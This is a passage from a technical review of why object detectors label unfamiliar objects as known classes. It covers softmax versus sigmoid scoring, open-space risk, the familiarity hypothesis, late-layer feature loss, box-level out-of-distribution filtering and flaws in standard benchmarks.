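Modest evidence for background isn't enough to prevent the error. The detector that Lee and colleagues tested used a threshold of about 0.57. To bring the cow score in our example below that, the background logit would have to rise from 2 to about 5.6, almost as high as the cow logit.

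Sigmoid detectors can also confidently label unknown objects as known classes. The example's score of 0.73 would pass a threshold of 0.57, and RetinaNet's false "cow" score of 0.77 corresponds to a logit of only 1.2. The example illustrates the arithmetic of the two functions rather than their relative error rates, because detectors trained with them would produce different logits for the same picture. Whether unknown objects actually lower all the logits together depends on the features the network has learned.

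### Why the background output doesn't catch every unknown object

The background class is meant to reject everything outside the known classes, but Dhamija and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic because the number of possible unknown classes is unlimited and a training set can contain only a few of them. The detector learns what background looked like in its training images, and an unfamiliar animal may look more like a known animal than like that background.

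Background is also an odd class, because it includes sky, walls, fragments of objects and unlabelled objects alike. Gu and colleagues built a detector that compares each region with vectors encoding the class names. The word "background" described the unmatched regions poorly, so they had the detector learn a single vector for all of those regions instead.

Many background examples show part of a labelled object. In the second stage of Mask R-CNN, a region counts as background if its IoU with the nearest labelled box is below 0.5, so a box around only a cow's head can be a background example. The background output therefore probably learns, in part, to respond to badly fitting boxes. A well-placed box around an elephant would not trigger that part of the response.

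A detector can also give a high "cow" logit to a region whose features are very different from those of any cow in training. The last layer usually computes each logit by multiplying each feature by a learned weight and adding up the results, and this sum keeps growing as the features move further in some directions. Dhamija and colleagues call this unbounded open-space risk, where "open space" means the range of possible features far from the training examples. They note that neither a background class nor independent class scores bound this risk, although both help to reject some unknown objects.

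A detector may report a known class even when background has the highest score. Dhamija and colleagues point out that detectors are evaluated on each class score separately, without checking whether background scored higher, because background often outscores the correct class even on known objects. If the threshold is 0.05, a region with 0.6 for background and 0.3 for cow therefore counts as a cow. This can't happen in a softmax detector with a threshold above 0.5, since the scores add up to 1.

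Finally, the background output has to reject every overlapping box that a detector places on an unknown object. Neighbouring boxes can get different labels, and Tang and colleagues found that a small shift near the object's boundary can be enough to change the label. If nine boxes on an elephant score 0.2 for "cow" and a tenth scores 0.8, duplicate removal keeps the tenth.

### Following 15,704 unknown objects through a detector

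*NEST* traces where unknown objects are lost or mislabelled inside a detector. The detector is trained to recognise the 20 VOC classes, and the test images contain 15,704 labelled objects from COCO's other 60 classes. The detector starts from randomly placed boxes, refines each one in six steps and assigns it a label. The paper counts an object as reached if at least one refined box overlaps it with an IoU of 0.5 or more.

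The first version of the detector has outputs for the known classes only. It boxes 67.3% of the unknown objects and gives each of those a known label. It labels trucks as cars in 66% of cases.

In this version, the detector has to assign the known class with the highest score, even if that score is low. The class scores come from independent sigmoids, so all 20 could be close to zero. The trace doesn't include known-class scores for these objects, and a confidence threshold might remove many of the labels. In Montoya and colleagues' tests, detectors with realistic thresholds mislabelled at most half of the near unknowns and fewer of the far ones. Those tests used other detectors and pictures, but they suggest that forced labels often don't have high confidence.

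In the second version, the detector also has a "not known" output, which covers both unknown objects and background. Only 0.4% of the unknown objects now have a known label on every box that reaches them. But the detector finds only 0.52% of the unknown objects, because it keeps the 100 highest-scoring detections per picture and most of those are background. For 61.1% of the unknown objects, a box labeled "not known" exists but doesn't make the top 100.

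The median "not known" score was 0.84 for background and 0.69 for unknown objects. According to the paper, this is probably because background clearly belongs to no known class, while an unknown object often resembles one. Training may add to the problem, since 95% to 99% of the training examples are labeled "not known", and nearly all of those must be background or badly placed boxes. Reversing the order, so that the lowest "not known" scores come first, raised the share of unknown objects found from 0.52% to 37.6%. A separately trained ranking score, the paper's proposed remedy, raised it to 43.5%.

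The fall to 0.4% also makes the labelling problem look closer to solved than it is. An object leaves that group once one of its boxes is labelled "not known", even if other boxes on it are still labelled "car" or "horse". In the same test, the complete detector, with its ranking score, still gave known labels to 4,376 boxes on unknown objects. Those boxes could be on as many as 28% of the unknown objects.

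## Why do the learned features fail to mark the object as unfamiliar?

The class scores come from a region's features, so a detector can reject a zebra only if those features set it apart from a horse and the later layers use the difference. A photograph of a zebra contains the evidence, most obviously the stripes. A detector trained on the VOC classes may still label the animal as a horse with high confidence. There are four main explanations:

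- Training fixes labels only where there are training examples, so the range of features labelled "horse" can extend far beyond any horse.
- The arithmetic of common networks raises confidence as an input is scaled up.
- The network detects familiar features and has nothing that responds to unfamiliar ones.
- The later layers discard the details that would distinguish an unknown object, since those details don't help to separate the known classes.

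All four could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about which unknown objects a detector will mislabel. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, whose final layers resemble the part of a detector that scores a region.

### Labels far from any training example

Suppose a classifier reduces each region to a single number. The training cows lie between −6 and −4, and the training horses between 4 and 6, so a boundary at 0 separates them. Every number above 0 gets the label "horse", including 50 and 5,000. No training example lies near those two values, so training never corrects the label there.

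Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, turned this problem into an exact measure, the open-space risk. In open space, far from the known data, a classifier has no good basis for assigning a label. For one class, let f(x) be 1 where the classifier assigns that class and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the open space that gets the label, and let S_o be a large ball that contains both O and the training examples of the class. The open-space risk is then

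R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_{S_o} f(x) dx

This risk is the fraction of the region labelled as the class that is open space. In the cow and horse example, suppose the ball runs from −100 to 100 and only the stretch from 4 to 6 counts as close to known horses. The label "horse" covers a length of 100, of which 98 is open space, so the risk is 0.98. With a ball ten times as large, the risk is 0.998.

Scheirer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs. A raccoon falls on the dog side of the boundary, where the label "dog" extends without limit. Their remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary parallel to the first. If the boundaries in our example were at 2 and 8, the label "horse" would cover a length of 6, of which 4 is open space, so the risk would be 0.67. A larger ball would not raise this risk.

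The formal definition of open-set recognition is minimising open-space risk plus a weighted measure of error on the training data. The ordinary training objective has no term for open space. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) applies the open-space risk ratio to several classes at once by combining the regions that get any known label. Bendale and Boult wrote in 2015 that nothing in deep networks satisfied the formal definition, even with a threshold on the softmax score.

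Open-space risk explains why the error is possible, but not which unknown objects will cause it. A large region labelled "horse" does no harm if no unknown object's features fall inside it. The definition also doesn't specify how far from the training data open space begins. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes a later version in which open space is everything more than a distance r from every training example.

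Whether a zebra lies in open space therefore depends on r and on the features. If the zebra's number is 9, it lies beyond the known horses, and the second boundary at 8 rejects it. If its number is 5.5, it lies among them, and no boundary can reject it without also rejecting some horses. Limiting open space would not help in this second case, because the features don't separate the zebra from the horses. This case probably matters a great deal, because detectors mislabel near unknowns most often.

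Distance from the training examples may also not be the right measure for a deep network. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) argues that drawing a ball around the known data suits only a few shallow models. It instead defines open space as the part of the positively labelled region where activations are lower than those of the training examples. Under this definition, weak activations distinguish an unknown object, rather than its distance from the known data.

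### Confidence that grows without limit

Many image networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost any input x, if x is multiplied by a number α, the softmax confidence of such a classifier in one of the classes approaches 1 as α grows.

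The proof has three steps. First, each ReLU unit is either on or off, and for a fixed on/off pattern, the logit for class k is a linear function of the input, v_k · x + a_k. There are finitely many patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many regions with flat sides. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

Second, αx moves along a straight line as α increases. It cannot leave a convex region and later return, and there are only finitely many regions, so it must eventually stay in one.

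Third, in that last region the logit for class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, which changes at a constant rate as α grows. One class, k*, has the highest rate, and every other class falls steadily further behind it. If g_l is the difference in rate between k* and class l, and c_l = a_l − a_k*, the confidence in k* is

1 / (1 + Σ_{l≠k*} e^(−α g_l + c_l))

Every term in the sum shrinks towards zero, so the confidence approaches 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same v in the region. Two classes can still tie for the highest rate, but only for a negligible set of inputs.

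With two classes, a g of 0.2 and no constants, the confidence rises from 0.55 at α = 1 to 0.88 at α = 10 and above 0.9999 at α = 50, without any new information about the input.

Radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues also considered, don't behave this way. Their logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples, so these networks give every class nearly the same probability far from the data.

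The theorem is correct but a weak explanation for a zebra labelled as a horse. Pixel values have a fixed range, so they can't be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. A photograph of a zebra has the same range of pixel values as a photograph of a horse, but in a different pattern.

They did find that the effect can reach valid images. They scaled up random noise until each of four networks was 99.9% confident, with median scaling factors from 1.5 to 28.1. When they brought the pixels back into the valid range, 98.7% to 99.9% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. These were images of extreme noise, though, so the test gives little idea of how a network treats an unfamiliar animal.

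The theorem also doesn't determine which class scores highest. In a softmax detector with a background output, the background confidence could approach 1, and the detector would then correctly report nothing. In a detector with separate sigmoid scores, scaling up the input could lower the logits for all known classes, so that every score approaches 0.

Montoya and colleagues found that detectors give confident known labels more often to unknown objects near the training data than to far ones. If distance from the training data were the main cause of open-set errors, the far objects should get such labels more often. Hein and colleagues got mixed results with classifiers. Their network for handwritten digits had an average top score of 0.82 on handwritten letters, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.46 on noise, so confidence fell as the images became less like digits. But their network for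 CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, averaged 0.76 on photographs from the related CIFAR-100 set and 0.83 on noise.

### Familiar features and missing ones

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) note in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that the largest logit is a fairly good signal of whether an image shows a known class. They hypothesize that such signals work mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

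Suppose four features respond to parts of a horse, each with an activation of 1 when that part is present and a weight of 2 in the "horse" logit. A horse activates all four and gets a logit of 8, while a suitcase activates none and gets 0. A zebra also activates all four and gets 8. The detector may have no feature for stripes. If it does, training gives that feature a negative weight for "horse" only if stripes help rule out horses in the training images.

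Real features rarely correspond to parts that people could name, but experiments support the general idea. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many features had an activation above 1. The count was about ten for images of the known classes and about six for images of the other four. Earlier work also found that the feature vectors of new classes are shorter overall, which places them nearer the centre of the feature space, where logits tend to be small. This is further evidence against the idea that unknown objects get confident labels because their feature vectors lie far from the centre.

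The two researchers then checked whether the missing activity came from the object or its surroundings. They trained a classifier on eight VOC classes, adding matching pictures from ImageNet, and treated seven other classes as new. In each test picture, they replaced the object with a heavily blurred copy and recorded which features changed. A feature whose activity dropped must have been responding to the object.

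They used these measurements to analyse why new objects get lower logits. For the new image with the smallest top logit, features that respond to familiar objects and raise the logit contributed 6.2 less than their average for known images. Features that familiar objects normally switch off, and that lower the logit when active, reduced it by another 1.1. All other features that responded to the object accounted for less than 0.2 of the shortfall. Across the 857 images of new classes, the features that respond to familiar objects accounted for almost all the variation in the novelty signal.

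Other new images activated these features more strongly than the average known image did. A zebra that looks much like a horse would be an example. It has the features the detector associates with horses, so the "horse" logit is high, and the stripes don't lower it.

The hypothesis thus explains a pattern that the ReLU theorem does not. The more an unknown object resembles a known class, the more familiar features it activates and the more likely it is to pass as known. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, call this the "familiarity trap". To weaken it, they trained a network on pictures of thousands of species to tell species apart while discouraging features that identify broader groups, such as families. On new species closely related to the known ones, this improved AUROC by up to 2% in relative terms. The gain is consistent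 with shared features causing the problem, but it is small.

Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that training on extra classes would help by producing more specific features. They chose ten known and ten new classes from CIFAR-100. They then trained one network on only the ten known classes and another on those ten plus the remaining 80. The AUROC of the largest known-class logit was 75.7% for the first network and 88.6% for the second. This fits the hypothesis but is not strong evidence for it, since the second network had seen nine times as many classes and might have been better for other reasons.

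Even where the hypothesis holds, a lack of familiar features is a weak sign that an object is new. In the VOC experiment, the largest logit separated known from new objects with an AUROC of only 67%. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects and left the new ones sharp, the AUROC fell to 54%, close to guessing. A horse half hidden behind a fence also lacks familiar features, so a threshold strict enough to reject most unknown animals could also reject many partly hidden horses.

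The elephant labelled as a cow at 0.96 is harder to explain this way, because an elephant should lack many of a cow's features. The softmax may be responsible, since its score can stay high if the missing features lower all the logits together, as in the earlier cow and horse arithmetic.

Even the raw logit may not show that the zebra is unfamiliar. Boult writes in *Learning and the Unknown* that "uncertain is not unknown", meaning that a system may not be uncertain about an unknown input. Averaging several networks or measuring their uncertainty would not help much if they all respond to the same horse-like features.

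### What the later layers keep

A network might miss the stripes because it never represents them. Dietterich and Guyer mention an experiment in which kittens that grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines were later virtually blind to lines in the other direction. They suggest that networks may likewise detect only the kinds of variation present in their training.

Alternatively, a network may represent the stripes in its middle layers and drop them later. Lee and colleagues tested this in detectors, where the early layers, called the backbone, compute general visual features. They point out that the later layers serve only to find and classify the known classes. In Faster R-CNN, these later layers start with the feature pyramid, which combines feature maps of several resolutions. The features for each region then pass through the two layers of the box head, and the detector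 computes the logits from the second. In Deformable DETR, the later layers start with the transformer.

To compare layers, Lee and colleagues needed a measure of how unusual a region's features are. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the features of known objects normally vary. If z is the region's feature vector, μ_c the average vector for known class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how features vary around their class averages and which of them vary together, the squared distance is

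d² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

When features vary independently, this means dividing each deviation by its usual size, squaring the results and adding them up. If one feature normally varies by about 2 and another by about 0.1, a deviation of 1 adds 0.25 for the first feature and 100 for the second. A small deviation can therefore make an object count as unusual if known objects rarely deviate in that way.

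The PLUM method takes each box's distance to the nearest known class and ranks it among the distances for known boxes of similar size. The table gives the resulting AUROC in percent, averaged over unknown objects from COCO and OpenImages.

| Detector and layer | Trained on VOC | Trained on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, last backbone stage | 93.0 | 96.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, feature pyramid | 82.3 | not measured |
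| Faster R-CNN, first box-head layer | 60.2 | 88.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, second box-head layer | 65.0 | 86.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, logits | 76.9 | 84.1 |
| Deformable DETR, last backbone stage | 92.9 | 94.4 |
| Deformable DETR, decoder | 48.8 | 87.6 |

In both detectors, the distance works best at the end of the backbone. On VOC, it works much worse after that point, and in Deformable DETR's decoder it is no better than guessing. The decline is much milder on BDD100K. The unknown objects there come from everyday photographs, which differ greatly from street scenes, so perhaps more of that difference remains in the later features.

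On VOC, the Faster R-CNN backbone beats the logits only with the ranking by size. Without it, the logits reached 78.0 and the last backbone stage 74.2. The backbone still beat the other later layers, as the feature pyramid reached 53.9 and the two box-head layers 54.7 and 58.5. In Deformable DETR, also without the ranking, the backbone reached 80.4 and the decoder 57.6.

Earlier training may also have contributed to the backbone's good results. Networks of this kind are usually pretrained on ImageNet, whose classes include zebras and elephants. Lang and colleagues trained their own models from scratch because such overlaps can make supposedly new classes easier to separate. The backbone results therefore don't prove that a network can represent a zebra well without having been trained on zebras.

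### Lost, or present but unused

The decline in the table could mean that the later layers have lost the evidence, or that the distance doesn't reflect it. For example, a layer might have one feature for a horse-like shape and another for stripes, so that a horse gives (3, 0) and a zebra gives (3, 2). If the "horse" logit is twice the shape feature, both animals get a logit of 6. The logit doesn't depend on the stripe feature, but a new classifier trained on the same layer could still use it to detect stripes. If the next layer passes on only the shape feature, both animals give 3 and the stripes are lost, because nothing computed from that number can tell the animals apart.

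The Faster R-CNN figures show that the second box-head layer held at least some evidence that the distance did not capture. The detector computes its logits from this layer alone, so they cannot hold evidence that the layer lacks, yet on VOC the AUROC rises from 65.0 in the layer to 76.9 at the logits. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a distance dilutes evidence held in only a few directions, since it adds up deviations in all of them. They also accept that a trained probe, a simple classifier fitted to the features of a frozen network, can still detect the evidence that remains in a late layer.

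Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, used probes of this kind on image classifiers to study neural collapse, in which the features of each known class shrink towards a single point during training. They built networks whose earlier part resisted collapse and whose later part encouraged it, trained them on 100 ImageNet classes, and then trained probes to classify images from eight other datasets.

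In a network called VGG17, the probe misclassified 66% of images when it used the collapsed part and 42% when it used the earlier part. Random guessing would have been wrong more than 95% of the time. Collapse had therefore made much, but far from all, of the detail about new classes unavailable to the probe.

However, the collapsed part was better at telling known images from new ones. Harun and colleagues used the energy score, which summarises the overall size of the logits, and set the threshold to keep 95% of known images. The network then accepted 65% of new images as known when using the collapsed part, and 88% when using the earlier part. Late layers can therefore lose detail about what a new object is and still give a better indication that it is new. Because both error rates are high and these classifiers were designed to collapse, the result doesn't contradict the PLUM comparison,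 but it is evidence against a general rule that later layers are worse at revealing unknown objects.

A successful probe shows that a layer contains some difference between the known and unknown examples, but that difference may have nothing to do with the objects. Lee and colleagues tested SAFE, a method that trains a small network on backbone features, on boxes containing only background from the same pictures as the known and unknown objects. The AUROC should have been 50%, no better than guessing, but it differed from that by up to 44 percentage points. SAFE had partly learned to recognise which collection a picture came from. A probe's failure isn't conclusive either, because a more flexible probe might succeed on the same features.

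The Mahalanobis distance also performed badly in Dietterich and Guyer's experiments, where it was computed from the last layer before the logits. Its AUROC was 45% to 63% on five tests, compared with 73% to 88% for the largest logit. Dietterich and Guyer attribute this to the distance using every feature, whereas each logit uses only the features relevant to its class. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results in late layers to the layers themselves.

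The late layers probably weaken the evidence that an object is unfamiliar and leave the rest in a form that is hard to detect with a distance. The distance alone doesn't explain the failure, since it reached 93.0 on VOC in the backbone. Some evidence must also survive the late layers, because the logits did much better than guessing. The *DualMem* result is consistent with this explanation, since a classifier trained on the detectors' internal features found unknown objects that the objectness scores had failed to separate from background.

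Backbone features can distinguish some unseen animals from known classes, but not all. PLUM rated the giraffe that Faster R-CNN had labelled as a horse as unusual as the most unusual 0.2% of known boxes of its size. The backbone features therefore contained evidence that the giraffe was unfamiliar, but the detector's later layers did not use it. PLUM also flagged some zebras that a single threshold for all box sizes had missed. But it accepted another zebra that looked more like a horse, so the distance in the backbone features was not enough to identify that animal as unfamiliar.

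## How does this differ from a classifier failing on an unfamiliar image?

Most methods for rejecting unfamiliar inputs come from work on image classifiers. These out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods score each input by how well it fits the training data and reject inputs that score below a threshold. A classifier's input is the whole image. If a cow-and-horse classifier is shown an elephant, it returns one label, which the OOD filter accepts or rejects.

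A detector may label some objects in a picture correctly and others wrongly. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) shows a picture of a car and an elephant in which the detector labels the elephant as a cow. Accepting the whole picture would keep the false "cow", and rejecting it would discard the car, so the filter has to judge each box separately. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes this as harder than judging whole pictures but better suited to real systems, because knowing which region is unfamiliar lets a system handle that object safely.

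A classifier scores every image it is given, but a detector scores only the regions it draws boxes around, so a filter that uses those scores can't flag an object the detector missed. In an example from Montoya and colleagues, the detector misses camels and also wrongly reports a car. If the filter rejects the "car", the usual test counts this as a success, even though the camels are still missed.

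### An ordinary street with one unknown object

A filter that checks whole pictures could still serve as an early warning, but it can easily miss a single unknown object. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) describes a road scene with cars, people and one unusual object, which may occupy only a few pixels.

Suppose the picture is 1000 by 600 pixels and the object is 100 by 60, or 1% of the area. If a filter gives ordinary pixels an oddness score of 0.10 and the object's pixels 1.0, the average over the picture is 0.109. If ordinary street pictures score between 0.08 and 0.12, this one passes, even though the object would stand out on its own. Real filters rarely average pixels like this, but they also reduce the picture to one number, so a small object can have little effect on it.

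*Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* (2023) reports a failure of this kind with GANomaly, a method that learns to reconstruct normal pictures and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of novelty. GANomaly had worked on small pictures that each showed one class. On driving scenes from BDD100K, a modified version produced good reconstructions but could not pick out the scenes with novel objects. Dilution may be the reason, but the method would also fail if it reconstructed the novel objects well.

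Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *RUNA* that an obvious remedy, cropping each box and treating it as a separate image, discards the surroundings, which can help distinguish an unknown object from a similar known one. Small or partly hidden objects are particularly difficult, and a detector trained on BDD100K may mistake them for vehicles.

RUNA combines features from the cut-out with features from the whole picture. With a detector trained on VOC, its FPR95 was 26% for unknown objects from OpenImages and 31% for those from COCO, compared with 49% and 50% for MCM, a method designed for whole pictures. RUNA was also tuned on a few examples of each known class, so the surroundings may explain only part of the difference.

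The background can also mislead a detector. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows a monkey on green grass labelled as a bird and an offshore drilling platform labelled as a boat, and attributes both errors largely to the background.

### How errors add up over boxes

A filter's threshold is usually set to keep 95% of known detections. For a classifier, this means the filter wrongly rejects one familiar picture in 20. If a picture has ten detections of known objects and the errors are independent, the chance that the filter keeps all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so it rejects at least one known object in about 40% of such pictures.

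Using a large pretrained detector, Wu and colleagues estimated that the 10,000 street scenes in the BDD100K test set contain 185,945 known objects, or about 19 per picture. If each known object has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly rejected, a picture with 19 of them has a 62% chance of at least one wrong rejection. The VOC test pictures contain only about 2.6 known objects each, so the problem is much less visible there.

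These percentages assume independence, but Lee and colleagues note that detections in the same picture depend on each other. Darkness or blur, for example, could make every known object in a picture look unfamiliar. If all ten boxes in a picture passed or failed together, only 5% of pictures would have a wrong rejection, but each of those would lose all ten objects. If the rejections never coincided, 50% of pictures would lose one object each. The average loss is half a box per picture in both cases, so an operator can't work out from the 5% rate alone how often a picture will be affected.

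If a stricter limit makes the filter wrongly reject only 0.5% of known boxes, the chance of any wrong rejection among ten known boxes is at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. But the filter then accepts more unknown objects. Lee and colleagues suggest that statistical methods for multiple tests could control the errors across a picture, but leave this to future work.

Wrong rejections can also outnumber correct ones. For a detector trained on BDD100K, PLUM, which compares a box's features with those of known objects, rejected about 76% of COCO unknown detections at the usual threshold, which wrongly rejects 5% of known ones. In a street image with 19 known boxes and one unknown box, a filter with these rates would reject an average of 0.95 known boxes and 0.76 unknown ones, so more than half of its rejections would be wrong, despite an AUROC of 95%. A classifier has the same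 problem when unfamiliar images are rare, but a detector can face this imbalance within a single image.

### Box size and the edge of the picture

Classifiers usually resize every image to the same dimensions, while a detector scores boxes that range from a few pixels across to the whole image, and some objects are cut off by the image edge. Lee and colleagues found that a box's size and whether it touches the edge change the scores of known objects, so a single threshold is much stricter for some boxes than for others.

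They illustrate this with invented distances, where a larger distance means a less familiar object. Known objects average 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, unknown objects average 12 and 2, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. If half the boxes are small, the single threshold that keeps 95% of known objects is 11.28. It rejects 10% of the small known objects and practically none of the large ones, but it also accepts practically every large unknown object. Separate thresholds of about 11.64 for small boxes and 1.64 for large ones would reject 5% of known objects and 64% of unknown ones at each size. The AUROC rises from 71% to 92%, although the distances are unchanged.

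PLUM applies this idea by sorting boxes into four size classes, with boundaries at 112, 224 and 448 pixels for the square root of the box's area. It also separates boxes that touch the edge of the picture from those that don't, which makes eight groups. It then ranks each box among known reference boxes from the same group:

u = (1 + m) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of reference boxes in the group, and m is the number of them that look at least as unfamiliar as the new box. If m is 19 and n is 999, u is 0.02, and a filter with a 5% limit rejects the box. If the reference boxes are representative of the known boxes in deployment, the filter wrongly rejects at most 5% of known boxes in every group.

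On VOC, ranking boxes within groups based on size alone raised the AUROC from 74.2% to 91.8% and lowered the FPR95 from 80.2% to 40.7%. This ranking doesn't change the order of boxes within a group, so the gain came from comparisons between boxes in different size groups. With one threshold for all boxes, the share of known boxes wrongly rejected ranged from 0.05% to 20.1% across the eight groups. Ranking within groups narrowed that range to 2.5–6.3%.

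On BDD100K, the filter still wrongly rejected 36.2% of known boxes in one group when the ranking accounted for size but not the edge. Accounting for both reduced the highest group rate to 5.3%.

Contact with the image edge also inflates filters' scores in the standard test. With Deformable DETR, 2.7% of known detections on BDD100K touched the edge, compared with 32% to 34% of unknown ones. The unknown objects come from everyday photographs, where the subject probably fills the frame more often than in a street scene. Edge contact alone would separate known from unknown with an AUROC of about 65%. When Lee and colleagues ranked boxes by edge contact as well as size, the AUROC for this detector fell from 95.9% to 94.8%. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because part of the higher one came from how people framed the photographs.

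The reference boxes PLUM uses for ranking come from the detector's training pictures, so they may not represent new pictures well, although wrong rejections stayed close to 5% in most groups. Ranking also can't make all unknown objects equally easy to reject. With VOC as the training set and COCO as the source of unknowns, the AUROC away from the edge was 84.8% for the smallest boxes and 94.2% for those between 224 and 448 pixels.

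The position of the box matters too, since a detector's box rarely fits an object exactly. Lee and colleagues shifted the boxes at random until their average IoU with the originals was 0.64. PLUM's AUROC fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. Two other methods, which used features from the detector's second box-head layer, lost 8 to 16 points.

### Testing boxes with labels for whole pictures

The standard test introduced with VOS gives every detection the label of its image, either "known" or "unknown only". This works for a classifier, which makes one decision per image. For a detector, the label is wrong if an "unknown only" street scene contains even one object from a known class, such as a car.

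Wu and colleagues checked the 1,852 OpenImages pictures in the test with a pretrained detector that recognises more than 500 categories. It found 220 known objects in 104 of the pictures (5.6%). These objects made up 12.75% of the detections by the VOC-trained detector and 13.77% of those by the BDD100K-trained one, and inflated their FPR95 by 9.85 and 5.58 percentage points, respectively.

The test counts a correctly detected car in these pictures as an error unless the filter rejects it. Let c be the share of "unknown" detections that are really known, and F the share of true unknowns that the filter accepts. If the filter accepts 95% of the known objects, as intended, the measured FPR95 is

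(1 − c)F + 0.95c

The inflation is therefore c(0.95 − F). When c is 12.75%, the inflation is 4.5 percentage points for a filter that accepts 60% of true unknowns and 9.6 points for one that accepts 20%. A perfect filter would appear to accept 12% of unknowns. Contamination raises the measured acceptance rate most for the best filters, which makes good and bad filters look more alike.

Montoya and colleagues found the same problem by looking through the pictures. They counted 106 pictures with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables and 4 with other known classes. In many of the table pictures, annotators had labelled the cutlery and food but not the table.

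Choosing images by their labels lets such objects through because the labels are incomplete. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had experts inspect 600 images from each of several datasets. The original labels missed 18.6% of visible objects in VOC and 13.1% in COCO. Many of the unlabeled objects are small, occluded or in crowds, so a detector may miss them too.

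Even if the known objects were removed, the test would still have no pictures containing both known and unknown objects. A filter could give every box in a picture the same score, based only on which collection the picture seemed to come from, and reach an AUROC of 100%. That filter could not separate the car from the elephant, because they are in the same picture and would get the same score.

Like SAFE, PLUM could to some extent tell the collections apart using boxes that contained only background. In the same check by Lee and colleagues, it reached an AUROC of 73.5% on one of its four pairs of collections. Some of its success on that pair may therefore come from differences between the photographs.

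Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023), in *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, kept a detector trained on VOC but took both known and unknown test objects from COCO. The AUROC of VOS fell from 87.5% to 74.4%, and its FPR95 rose from 49.1% to 81.7%, no better than the 81.6% from using the detector's highest softmax score.

Lee and colleagues ran a similar check and got a different result for VOS. Its AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, while SAFE's fell by 28.4. They used only known detections that matched a labelled object of the predicted class, which may have left out difficult cases and could explain the disagreement. The evidence that SAFE relies on the source of the picture is strong, but the evidence for VOS is mixed.

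Testing known and unknown objects in separate images can also favour settings that would work badly when both appear together. The method of Görnhardt and colleagues uses a second model to look for the predicted class, and accepts a detection if that model finds the class in an overlapping box. Requiring an IoU of only 0.1 gave the best results on the standard test, but the researchers warn that this may not hold elsewhere. If a real cow stood beside an elephant mislabelled "cow", the cow's box could overlap the elephant's enough to confirm the false label.

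### Unknown objects in the calibration pictures

The "known" pictures have the opposite flaw, because some contain unlabelled unknown objects. Researchers use these pictures to set the filter's threshold so that it keeps 95% of known detections. If the detector labels a camel in one of them as a known class and the filter correctly rejects that detection, the procedure counts the rejection as an error.

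Suppose the calibration images produce 1,000 detections, 30 of them on unknown objects that look less familiar than any known object. The procedure allows 50 rejections. The filter rejects the 30 unknown objects first, so it can reject only 20 of the 970 known objects, or about 2%. The resulting threshold is looser than intended and lets through more unknown objects during the test.

Wu and colleagues estimated how common such objects are, again with a pretrained model. They found 8,129 unknown objects in 1,652 of the 10,000 BDD100K pictures (16.52%) and 746 in 430 of the 4,952 VOC pictures (8.69%). These are about 4% and 6% of all the objects counted, similar to the 5% allowance. The real effect is probably smaller, because only unknown objects that the detector boxes as known classes affect the threshold. They did not measure how much this flaw changes the FPR95.

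Unusual known objects also loosen the threshold. The VOC bird class includes birds with rare shapes and colours, some of which the filter scores as less familiar than most unknown objects. When Wu and colleagues removed such unusual objects, the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbour filter fell from 53.8% to 44.7%. They recommend reporting both figures. The higher one matters more for deployment, because a working system will have to handle unusual birds too.

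Filters look worse than they are when the "unknown only" pictures contain known objects or the calibration pictures contain unknown ones. Differences between the collections can make filters look better than they are. The published figures could therefore overstate or understate how well a filter works, depending on the filter.

### What carries over from classification

Detectors and classifiers are both often overconfident about unfamiliar objects, and their last stages are similar enough that many filters designed for classifiers can run on detections with little change. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the simplest of these filters, the highest softmax score, had an AUROC of about 82% to 83% on VOC and 76% to 77% on BDD100K. Confidence therefore still helps distinguish known objects from unknown ones.

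The best method for filtering out unfamiliar inputs to a classifier may not be the best for a detector. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* reports a similar mismatch for methods that judge individual pixels. The best pixel-level methods were adapted from whole-image methods, but not necessarily from the ones that worked best on whole images.

Classifiers and detectors also both mistake unknown objects for known classes that they resemble. After Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their detector on similar unknown objects and added a filter, it still labelled a white tiger cub as a cat and a narrow bench as a chair.

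In classification, near unknowns are generally harder to reject than far ones. For detectors, Montoya and colleagues found that filters correctly flagged about 14% of near unknowns but only about 3% to 9% of farther ones, depending on the filter, largely because the detectors rarely drew boxes around farther objects.

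## Do detectors that take class names as text still make the error?

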